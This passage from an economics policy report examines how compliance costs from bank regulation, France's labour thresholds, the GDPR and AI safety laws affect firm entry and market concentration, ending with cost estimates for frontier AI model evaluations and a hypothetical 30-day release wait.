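Staff accounted for more than 60 percent of compliance spending. To test whether larger banks spent less relative to their size because they complied less well, Dahl, Meyer and Neely checked the confidential ratings that supervisors give each bank's management. The ratings were no worse at larger banks, so economies of scale are the more likely explanation.

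If the smallest banks could have complied for 2.9 percent of their expenses, each would have saved about $109,000 a year. For a bank with $60 million in assets that earns 1 percent on them, that would equal 18 percent of its $600,000 profit, a disadvantage that might well discourage a founder. Trebbi and colleagues found a different pattern across the economy, where the smallest firms spend the least. Perhaps banks differ because even the smallest has to satisfy a federal supervisor.

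But the survey doesn't measure how much of this spending the rules caused. A careful bank would check its borrowers and audit its books without any law, so its reported compliance costs depend on how much of that work it counts as compliance. Dahl, Meyer and Neely warn that small banks may exaggerate the burden and that respondents may not be typical. Results also vary between surveys. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* describes a report on the surveys from 2014 to 2016. It put compliance at nearly 10 percent of expenses for the smallest banks and just over 5 percent for those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets, a gap of about twofold instead of threefold.

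A survey of spending in 2014 doesn't show what Dodd-Frank added, either, because some banking rules are much older than the act. The duty to identify new customers, for example, dates from 1970. In another survey, which McCord and colleagues cite, the typical small bank went from one compliance employee to two in the three years after the act. Yet the official accounts of banks with less than $1 billion in assets show no significant change in noninterest expenses relative to assets from 2007 to 2013. Either the added cost was small or the banks saved the money elsewhere.

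Compliance may also have encouraged owners to sell. Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest* reports that 85 percent of bankers in one survey called regulatory costs important when they considered offers to buy their bank. This is a reason to take mergers seriously as a possible effect of compliance costs, but a banker can call these costs important and still sell mainly because of the price. Siems (2025), chief economist of the state supervisors' association that runs the survey, recommends more research on the costs' causal effects.

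### Inferring a cost from banks that stay small

Economists can study how far banks go to escape a rule instead of relying on what banks say about it. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) did this for the $10 billion threshold in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. Under the original act, a bank that crossed the threshold had to run yearly stress tests, which check whether it could survive a severe recession, and have a risk committee with independent directors. It also came under supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and faced a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments.

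A bank that would naturally grow to $10.2 billion can escape all this by staying just below $10 billion. To measure this bunching, economists first need to know how many banks of each size there would be without the rule. There are many small banks and few large ones, and the numbers decline smoothly in between. Alvero and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to banks with between $3 billion and $40 billion. The made-up numbers below show how the rule changes the distribution if every bank hits the size it aims for:

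| Assets | Banks without the rule | Banks with the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 126 | 126 | 0 |
| $9–10 billion | 100 | 179 | +79 |
| $10–11 billion | 81 | 2 | −79 |
| $11–12 billion | 67 | 67 | 0 |

There are 79 more banks below the $10 billion threshold than the smooth curve predicts. They must have come from just above it, where the curve predicts 81 banks between $10 billion and $11 billion. So the banks that shrank would otherwise have had up to about $10.97 billion in assets, and larger banks preferred to accept the rules.

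Real data are messier because deposits flow in and out and banks miss their targets. Alvero and colleagues therefore estimated the curve, the amount of random scatter and the cost of the rules together, choosing the values that best fit the observed bank sizes. Before the crisis, there were 1.09 banks with $10–11 billion for every bank with $9–10 billion, compared with 0.42 under Dodd-Frank. The researchers found no bunching at $10 billion before the act and none at $20 billion or $40 billion after it, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the bunching at $10 billion under the act.

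The last step is to turn the distance that banks shrink into a cost. In the model, a bank has to pay more for funds as it grows, so a smaller bank earns a higher margin on each dollar. Let d be the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. If it shrinks to the threshold, its assets fall by a factor of e^(−d), but its margin rises by a factor of 1 + d. It therefore keeps (1 + d)e^(−d) of its profit. The largest bank that shrinks must lose about as much by shrinking as it would by complying, which gives

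cost of the rules as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d)

Alvero and colleagues estimated that this bank would have had $10.973 billion in assets, so d is 0.093 and the cost is 0.41 percent of profit. The bank gives up 9 percent of its assets to avoid such a small cost because the last assets it adds earn almost nothing after it pays for the funds. If banks had been willing to shrink from $12 billion, the same formula would give a cost of about 1.5 percent of profit.

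An average bank earns 1.6 percent of its assets a year, so the cost at the threshold was about $650,000. Crossing the next threshold, at $50 billion, cost another 0.11 percent of profit. A bank of that size paid $4.16 million a year in total, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Earlier surveys gave much higher figures, including 9.9 percent of profit in a survey of ten banks.

Alvero and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to compare the expenses of banks above and below $10 billion before and after the act, and found no significant increase for the larger banks. They don't conclude that the rules cost nothing, because the banks with the most to lose could avoid them by shrinking, and costs such as lost card fees don't appear as expenses. A similar null result for AI developers would need the same caution.

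The 0.41 percent estimate depends on how hard it is for a bank to shrink. If a bank can get under the threshold by selling some bonds, even a low regulatory cost would produce a lot of bunching, and the formula would overstate the cost. If shrinking is harder than the model assumes, the formula understates it. The estimate also covers only the added cost of crossing the threshold, not the cost of rules that apply on both sides. It includes the effect of a cap on card fees, which isn't a safety rule, so only part of the 0.41 percent is a safety compliance cost in the sense used here.

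### The 50-employee threshold in France

The same method works for any rule that starts to apply at a certain firm size, provided enough firms are near that size. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. That is a much heavier burden than 0.41 percent of profit, since most firms pay far more in wages than they earn in profit.

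In France, the harm came from productive firms staying too small, not from a shortage of firms. This lowered the demand for workers and held down wages, which benefited small firms but hurt workers and larger firms. A threshold can therefore leave an economy with more small firms and less output. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, allowing for how slowly French wages adjust.

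Disclosure rules can have the same effect on size. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that listed American companies bunch below the thresholds at which disclosure and governance rules apply. These rules are closer than stress tests to the duties in the state AI laws.

### What happened when Congress relaxed the rules

In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $100 billion or $250 billion, depending on the requirement, and exempted banks below $250 billion from the act's stress tests. If bunching measures the cost of regulation, it should have declined after these changes, and it did. Alvero and colleagues' estimate for the $10 billion threshold fell by about half, and their estimate for the $50 billion threshold fell almost to zero. The cap on card fees still started at $10 billion, which may explain why some banks continued to stay below that size.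 These estimates use only six quarters of data, up to the end of 2019, and assume that the underlying size distribution had not changed.

The 2018 reform was a poor test of whether regulation deters founders, because small banks were already exempt from some of the provisions that Congress relaxed and so had less to gain. Alvero and colleagues note that entry recovered somewhat after 2018, but it averaged fewer than seven new banks a year from 2010 to 2024.

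Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) also simulated how the thresholds affected the whole industry. In their model, the original rules reduced the number of banks by 0.18 percent, and the relaxed rules reduced it by 0.09 percent. Profits fell most, by 1.3 percent, at banks with more than $50 billion in assets, but these banks' share of all assets rose very slightly. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay under the thresholds, and fewer small banks entered because their prospects were a little worse.

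### How much of the consolidation the rules explain

Between 2007 and 2013, 14 percent of banks disappeared, but Dodd-Frank's size thresholds explain almost none of that loss. In the simulation, the thresholds reduced the number of banks by only 0.18 percent. However, the simulation leaves out the rules that apply to the smallest banks, and those rules are the most likely to have deterred founders.

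Combining the two counterfactuals gives a rough estimate of how many banks were lost because regulation reduced entry. McCord and Prescott attribute 567 of the 836 lost banks to weak entry. If 75 percent of the fall in entry would have happened without new regulation, then regulation accounts for at most 25 percent of the 567, or about 140 banks, which is 17 percent of the total decline. Using 61 percent instead of 75 raises the estimate to about 220 banks, or 26 percent. Both figures overstate the effect of regulation in one respect, because they include every missing bank that the economy doesn't explain, even some from before 2010. But they leave out banks that sold themselves to escape compliance costs.

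They also take the weak economy as given. The same rules might have deterred many more founders in a healthy economy, and nobody has yet separated the rules' effect from that of technology in the years since interest rates recovered. The most defensible conclusion is that regulation contributed to the lack of new banks but caused less than half of the consolidation up to 2013, and that its share since then is unknown.

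Even a large effect on entry would have changed the national market very little. If all 567 missing banks had opened with the usual $33 million in assets, their combined assets would have been about $19 billion, less than half those of a single $50 billion bank. Entry can matter more in local markets, because most people and small businesses bank close to home. The average county has an HHI of about 3,300 in Adams and Gramlich's data. In a county with two equal banks, adding a third bank of the same size would reduce the HHI from 5,000 to 3,333.

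## Studies of European privacy law and digital markets

Software firms, like AI developers, sell across borders, whereas most bank customers use a bank nearby. The best-studied rule for such firms is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016 and enforced since 25 May 2018. It limits what firms may do with personal data, including website visitors' IP addresses and cookie identifiers. Firms must protect this data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches and delete it when people ask. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

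The GDPR is easier to study than any frontier AI law because it took effect on one date, in one jurisdiction, for millions of firms. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, put the number at more than 20 million. Like the AI laws, the GDPR lets a company release a product without waiting for a regulator's approval. But Jiménez Hernández points out that it has no minimum size threshold, whereas the American AI laws spare start-ups the heavier duties. Because the GDPR is harsher on newcomers in that respect, its effects on entry may overstate those of a law like California's.

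### Why a data rule might favour large firms

Critics of AI safety rules usually have fixed compliance costs in mind. The GDPR imposes some of these, such as the salary of a data protection officer, but it can also deprive firms of useful data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research showing that the price of an online advertisement falls by half without a cookie identifier. A small company that depends on targeted advertising could therefore lose much of its income even if it spent nothing on compliance. A large company may lose less, because people may be more willing to consent to data collection by a firm they know.

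Customers may also choose large suppliers because they seem safer. A website that shares its visitors' data with a vendor takes a legal risk, so it may keep Google and drop an unknown competitor that complies just as well. The vendor market then becomes more concentrated even if no vendor has spent anything on compliance.

Only the fixed cost matches the usual claim about AI safety rules. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't take away data that a developer needs. The frontier AI laws also place their duties on the developer, so a business that buys access to a model has less legal reason to avoid a small supplier. Any gains large firms made under the GDPR support the critics only to the extent that fixed costs caused them.

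### Websites and their vendors

Johnson and colleagues studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and other services. When someone opens a page, the browser also contacts the site's vendors, so researchers can record which ones it uses. The sample combined the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide, for a total of more than 27,000 after removing duplicates. They scanned the home pages 14 times between May and December 2018, always appearing to visit from France.

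| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors and the concentration index rose by 17 percent. The index for all vendors is low because it treats unrelated services as one market and most sites use many vendors at once. Among vendors of visitor statistics, the index was already above 4,000.

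Websites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google also lost customers; the share of sites using its visitor-statistics service, for example, fell from 78 to 72 percent. But its rivals lost proportionally more, so Google's share of all website-vendor links rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly.

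This study has no comparison group, because websites outside the EU must also comply if they target people in the EU, and some sites applied their new privacy measures to all visitors. Johnson and colleagues instead compared the same sites before and after the deadline, but they had only one scan from before it. They argue that the law caused the drop in vendors because three quarters of it came within about two days of the deadline. It is hard to think of another cause that would act so quickly on every large category of vendor. Sites with no EU visitors also cut fewer vendors than sites with a few EU visitors.

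Sites with few EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European audience. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site with few European readers gains little from them but risks as large a fine as a site with the same revenue that depends on them. The EU's AI Act also bases its fines on worldwide turnover, so foreign developers with few European customers may be the most likely to pull back from the EU.

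The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising remained about 6 percent more concentrated. The number of vendors per site had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the GDPR, so a return to the old level may still amount to a small lasting loss. Weak enforcement could explain much of the recovery. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and 21 of 30 told the EU's central privacy body that they lacked the resources to enforce it properly. None imposed a major fine over website tracking until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million. Johnson and colleagues also examined two later events that made enforcement seem more likely, a revision of the industry's consent standard in autumn 2020 and a French compliance deadline in spring 2021. Both times, websites dropped vendors and concentration rose again.

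The evidence suggests that concentration rose because of websites' own choices of vendor. If fixed costs had overwhelmed vendors, many would have left the market, but hardly any did. The largest vendor to disappear from mainly European sites had been on only 101 of them. Concentration rose by the same 25 points whether or not a site used a standard tool for asking visitors' consent, so visitors' greater trust in familiar names doesn't explain the rise either. The remaining explanation is that websites preferred large vendors, either because they were the safer option or because they offered a better product, and Johnson and colleagues can't tell which. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), keeps the 15 and 17 percent figures.

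### The apps that disappeared

The most dramatic results come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* adds that the remaining apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law.

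Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the number of exits. They argued that other changes in the Play Store might explain the disappearances better. For example, if Google removed abandoned apps in the same months, a before-and-after count would include those removals in the GDPR's effect. This objection is more serious for the apps than for the websites, because other causes have far more time to affect a count of apps over several quarters than to produce a drop within two days.

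Critics also object that many of the apps that vanished had few users. Janßen and colleagues respond with a model of the app market that estimates usage as well as the number of apps. They use it to predict that the GDPR reduces total app usage by about a third in the long run, and consumers' benefit from apps by a similar amount. They could not observe these long-run effects because their data end in October 2019.

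How much users lose when fewer apps launch depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose developers normally launch 1,000 apps, of which 10 become popular. If nobody can predict which ones, halving the number of launches loses about five popular apps. But if developers have a good idea of their chances, those with the least promising apps will give up first, and users may lose almost nothing. Frontier AI is probably closer to the second case in that investors examine a laboratory's prospects carefully before they pay for a training run, though they can still be badly wrong about which laboratory will succeed.

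The exits are consistent with either a fixed compliance cost or a loss of advertising income, and the counts alone don't distinguish between the two. Even a trivial compliance duty can lead a developer to withdraw an app that earns €50 a year, because the app isn't worth a day of the developer's time. Most of the affected apps probably cost very little to create, so they are better evidence about small AI applications than about companies that train models.

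### Venture deals in Europe and America

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares investment in young European technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States and in the rest of the world. After the law took effect in May 2018, European companies completed fewer deals and raised less money relative to both groups. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that work with data and those that sell to consumers. It was considerably smaller in the period between the law's adoption in 2016 and May 2018.

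The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. ITIF (2018) reported 18 percent fewer deals, using the first version of the study, which covered only a few months under the GDPR. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* gives a 36 percent drop in investment for the journal version.

Difference-in-differences overstates Europe's loss if investors shift money to America, just as it would overstate a state's loss if founders moved across the border. Suppose investors put $100 million into each region and then move $10 million from Europe to America because of the GDPR. Europe receives $90 million and America $110 million. The estimated loss is $20 million, although Europe lost only $10 million.

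Later research suggests that the investors who pulled back were mainly American. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that American investment in EU deals fell by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year, while European investment showed no statistically significant decline. A revised analysis, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also compares industries that depend heavily on personal data with industries that don't. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2 percent in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to fund a company alone.

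If a fixed compliance cost had made European start-ups less profitable, European investors should have pulled back too. They may have had fewer alternatives at home, but the difference between European and American investors fits better with foreigners finding it hard to judge how an unfamiliar law would affect a distant company. The drop in American investment also eased over time, as it should if investors were learning about the law's effects. For AI rules, this suggests that some of the early loss of funding may come from uncertainty and fade as the requirements become familiar. But even a temporary loss can put a start-up out of business if it needs money that year, and companies that had never raised capital suffered most.

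### The cost of data for small and large firms

Demirer and colleagues came closest to measuring how the burden varies with size. They used a large cloud-computing company's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they bought from 2015 to 2021. They compared more than 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of American firms in the same industries with similar earlier usage. They left out multinationals, which the GDPR covers only in part.

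European and American firms had followed similar trends for two years before the GDPR. Relative to American firms, EU firms' data storage fell by 13 percent in the first year after the GDPR and by 26 percent in the second, while their computing fell by 8 percent and then 15 percent. These effects grew over time, unlike the change in website vendors. The results were similar for firms that used only this cloud provider and for start-ups, which rarely own much hardware. This suggests that the declines were not simply due to firms moving their data to another provider or to their own machines.

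To turn these quantities into a cost, Demirer and colleagues first estimated how firms respond to ordinary price changes. Suppose a 10 percent rise in the price of storage normally leads firms to keep about 4 percent less data for each hour of computing. If European firms now keep 8 percent less than comparable American ones, and prices haven't changed, they are behaving as if data had become a little over 20 percent more expensive. The actual estimated cost increase was 22 percent on average, 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms, and 14 percent for the largest fifth.

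The effect on total costs was much smaller because data is a small share of firms' spending. Production costs rose by 0.6 percent for software companies and by less than 0.1 percent for manufacturers. If small and large software companies spend similar shares of their budgets on data, the 15-point gap between them amounts to about a third of 1 percent of production costs. A disadvantage of that size would rarely stop anyone from founding a software company.

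But this is the cost of using data, which grows with the amount a firm keeps. Demirer and colleagues did not measure fixed compliance costs, the subject of the critics' argument. Their sample also includes only firms that were already using the cloud well before May 2018, so it contains no start-ups that the GDPR deterred.

Surveys cited in this literature put the total cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The small-business figure can't be typical. If each of 20 million firms had paid $1.7 million, the total would have been $34 trillion, more than the EU produces in a year. The surveys presumably reached firms with unusually large privacy departments.

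If the GDPR caused the cuts in storage, they should have been larger where enforcement was stricter. Storage fell by about 6 points more in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness, but the difference was not statistically significant. The measure of strictness came from a 2008 survey of firms' opinions, so it may be a poor guide to what regulators did ten years later.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

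Researchers have begun to apply the same designs to the EU's AI Act, with conflicting results. Since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, founders appear to have started fewer AI companies in the EU relative to the United States. Yet approvals and patents for AI medical products show no lasting change.

The choice of date is a problem for these comparisons. The GDPR took effect two years after its adoption. Investors reacted mainly after that date, and websites waited until the last few days before it. If AI companies behave similarly, the Act's effect on developers of general-purpose models should appear after August 2025, when their duties began, or August 2026, when enforcement began. Most companies that build high-risk applications won't face their duties until December 2027. A decline that began in 2021 could still reflect founders anticipating the Act, but the investment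 boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a strong competing explanation, because much of that money went to American companies, which are the comparison group.

Investment totals can also mislead. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI receives nearly half of the world's venture capital but only 27 percent of Europe's. That gap could come from regulation, Europe's smaller pool of capital or a few very large American deals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73 percent of the value of AI investment worldwide. In the European data for 2025, computing infrastructure seems to take 65 percent of AI venture capital, but only 28 percent when the data are limited to EU member states. In an investment total, one €1.5 billion deal can offset the loss of 300 deals worth €5 million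 each, so a study of entry should count deals, especially first deals.

In an October 2025 survey, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent said they had not, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The main reasons for the changes were data handling and safety checks. The GDPR, in effect since 2018, largely governs data handling, and privacy law has delayed some AI releases in Europe, so it may account for part of what these developers attribute to AI regulation.

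## Estimates of what AI safety rules cost developers

Developers can report in a survey that AI rules made them change a product without reporting what the change cost. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* tried to estimate what such rules would cost for frontier models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published it in December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The 1.34 percent used earlier to illustrate Cournot's model comes from this analysis.

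The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer would have had to test it for foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and set up a quality management system (written procedures for checking its own work).

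### A 2023 estimate for frontier models

The first of the estimate's three parts is testing by the developer's own staff. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, The Future Society assumed five additional people for three months at San Francisco salaries. Three are operations or legal officers at €200,000 a year, and two are researchers at about €425,000 who attack the model to find its weaknesses. In the estimate, this work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

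The second part is external evaluation. Outside experts work ten days a month at $3,000 a day, the developer assigns one and a half of its own staff to help them, and the evaluator charges another €30,000 for support. A one-month evaluation therefore costs about €92,000. The Future Society assumed that 10 percent of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fail and need a second evaluation. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it assumed that each evaluation would take three months and that 90 percent would fail the first one.

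Documentation and quality management make up the third part, at a flat €360,000 for a model of any size.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
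| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society gives 1.34 percent for the smallest model, apparently because it rounded each part down before adding them.

From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises by a factor of about 1.7, while the investment rises by a factor of about 33. Both sides of the debate can use these numbers, because the burden is small for every developer in the table, but the smallest pays €13.60 for every €1,000 it invests and the largest pays €0.71. Under the Act as adopted, the heavier duties normally start at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the smallest developer would avoid most of them.

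These economies of scale are mostly an assumption, because nobody measured how testing costs grow with a model's size. If testing costs grew in proportion to investment, testing the largest model would cost about €15 million, and the compliance share would fall only from 1.36 to 0.78 percent.

The shares also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips and a year of salaries, which comes to €457 million for GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes only energy and the part of the hardware's value used up in the final training run, which comes to $40 million. The compliance cost for GPT-4, about $1.1 million, is 0.22 percent of the first figure and 2.8 percent of the second. The Future Society chose the larger figure because it thought frontier developers had to buy their own chips. An entrant that can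 rent them faces a lower natural entry cost, so compliance is a larger share of its investment.

The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules than those then proposed. Its preference for regulation doesn't seem to have lowered its estimate of compliance costs, since it assumed high salaries, the strictest draft and frequent failures. But the investment figure it chose made those costs look small as a share of investment.

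### Where the 17 percent figure comes from

A much higher estimate, 17 percent, has circulated since 2021, when DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described it as a share of total AI investment costs. The figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which examined what became the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Its example is an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. Complying with five requirements would take 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, a fifth of another employee's time, €5,000 of security testing and €500 of data. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

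Renda and colleagues applied this percentage only to high-risk systems, which they assumed would make up about 10 percent of AI systems. They also expected companies to be doing some of the required work already, which lowered their cost estimate to €18,629, or 11 percent.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, announced that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, a claim summarised in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. That figure equals 17.2 percent of €182 billion, the total AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 under Renda and colleagues' higher forecast. Their own cost figures for the same years add up to €4.4 billion, which covers only high-risk systems, allows for work already under way and includes the cost of certification.

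CEPS, one of the institutes behind the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the larger figure grossly exaggerated the cost. A few weeks earlier, in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller had argued that the main question was how many systems would count as high-risk. That was a fair point while the law's scope was undecided, but it can't justify applying the percentage to all AI spending. Both figures are still in use. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) repeats the total, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites compliance costs of up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense.

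The 17 percent figure cannot sensibly be applied to a frontier model. Seventeen percent of the €457 million investment in GPT-4 would be €78 million, about 75 times what The Future Society estimated for a stricter draft. A cost of €29,277 would be less than 0.01 percent of that investment.

For start-ups that build high-risk applications, the more important figure in the study by Renda and colleagues is the cost of a quality management system. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and certify its first product, and €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the low end of their range, the first year costs a firm with 10 employees about €177,000, or €17,700 per employee. A firm with 100 employees pays about €264,000, or €2,640 per employee. This strong economy of scale is also partly an assumption, because the figures come mainly from one expert at Philips and the researchers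 assumed that half of most set-up costs were fixed.

Even an accurate estimate of total compliance costs would not show whether they deter entry. The UK government made this point in its evidence on AI regulation, where it criticised analyses that estimate compliance costs but ignore their effects on small firms and the market.

### Official estimates of reporting hours

American agencies usually estimate the burden of a reporting rule in hours. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models and computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the first survey to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works this out to 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists use for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500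 a year.

Rinehart, who works at AEI, doubted such official figures. He asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with this rule and with two sets of California privacy regulations, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions. The California regulations apply to ordinary businesses that handle personal data, possibly as many as 52,326, so the estimates for those regulations are weak evidence of frontier developers' costs.

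| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting on frontier AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart concludes that agencies may systematically underestimate the burden. The table only partly supports this, because for the federal rule ChatGPT's estimate is below the official one and Grok's is close to it. More importantly, none of these numbers records what a company actually spent. A language model may repeat complaints about paperwork from its training data, and the estimates for one rule differ by a factor of four. Rinehart calls all of the estimates heroic and offers the AI ones as a rough check.

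There are better reasons to distrust the official figures. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. Industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low for the frontier AI rule. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per developer, up to 24 times the $33,500 above. Even that would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, so the dispute over hours matters little to whether reporting deters entry at the frontier.

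### The same estimate at 2026 costs

Developers now spend far more than they did when The Future Society made its estimate. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The cost of a single training run has grown more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data and finds that the cost of the most expensive run to date has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, the most expensive run has cost about $400 million.

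Current prices for external evaluations and the size of safety teams are harder to establish. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, let alone identify its safety staff. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Such a warning need not include an estimate of what reducing the risk would cost.

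The best we can do is extend the 2023 estimate. Training a leading model now takes about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as the largest model that The Future Society considered. By its rule, internal evaluation would take another third longer and cost €859,000. If the other two parts of the estimate stay the same, the total would be €1.63 million, or about $1.76 million at the exchange rate used in 2023. A newcomer that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, just enough to reach the threshold in the American state laws, would pay €1.41 million, or about $1.53 million.

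The newcomer's training cost is less certain. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and the same amount of computing should cost less now. Salaries and evaluation fees have probably risen, so the last column shows the effect of a compliance cost ten times as high.

| Spending used for comparison | Amount | Compliance share | Share if compliance costs ten times as much |
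|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's training run | $100 million | 1.53 ÷ 100 = 1.5% | 15% |
| A leading developer's training run | $400 million | 1.76 ÷ 400 = 0.44% | 4.4% |
| Anthropic's computing for a quarter, with one new model | $10 billion | 1.76 ÷ 10,000 = 0.018% | 0.18% |

The first two rows overstate the burden because a final training run is only part of what a model costs. Denain and Wu explain that companies first spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model but left out the cost of a more powerful model it had used to train V3. The Future Society's estimate for a 10²⁴ FLOP model, about $890,000, would be 15 percent of that $6 million and a smaller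 share of V3's full cost.

The newcomer's 1.5 percent is therefore closer to an upper limit, unless evaluations have become much more expensive. If they have, they could cost 15 percent as much as a training run, which is more than the added cost that kept the third plant out of the made-up cement region. The most useful figure to find out is the price of a thorough evaluation in 2026.

### What a 30-day wait would cost

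All these estimates cover work and fees. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that companies would lose money while waiting for certification but did not estimate how much. The Future Society also left out the cost of delay.

Suppose a future law made every developer wait 30 days after training a model before releasing it. The AI Act and the three state laws require no such wait. Assume that a rival's better model makes each new model obsolete twelve months after its training ends, regardless of its release date. The figures below are invented, except for the training and paperwork costs, which follow the estimates above. Gross profit means revenue minus the cost of running the model.

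| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit from existing models | $1 billion a month | None |
| Added gross profit from the new model | $200 million a month | $20 million a month |
| Training cost | $400 million | $100 million |
| Staff and other running costs | Paid from existing sales | $10 million a month |
| Gain from the model over twelve months, with no rule | $2 billion | $20 million |
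| With paperwork only | $1,998 million | $18.5 million |
| With a 30-day wait only | $1.8 billion | $0 |

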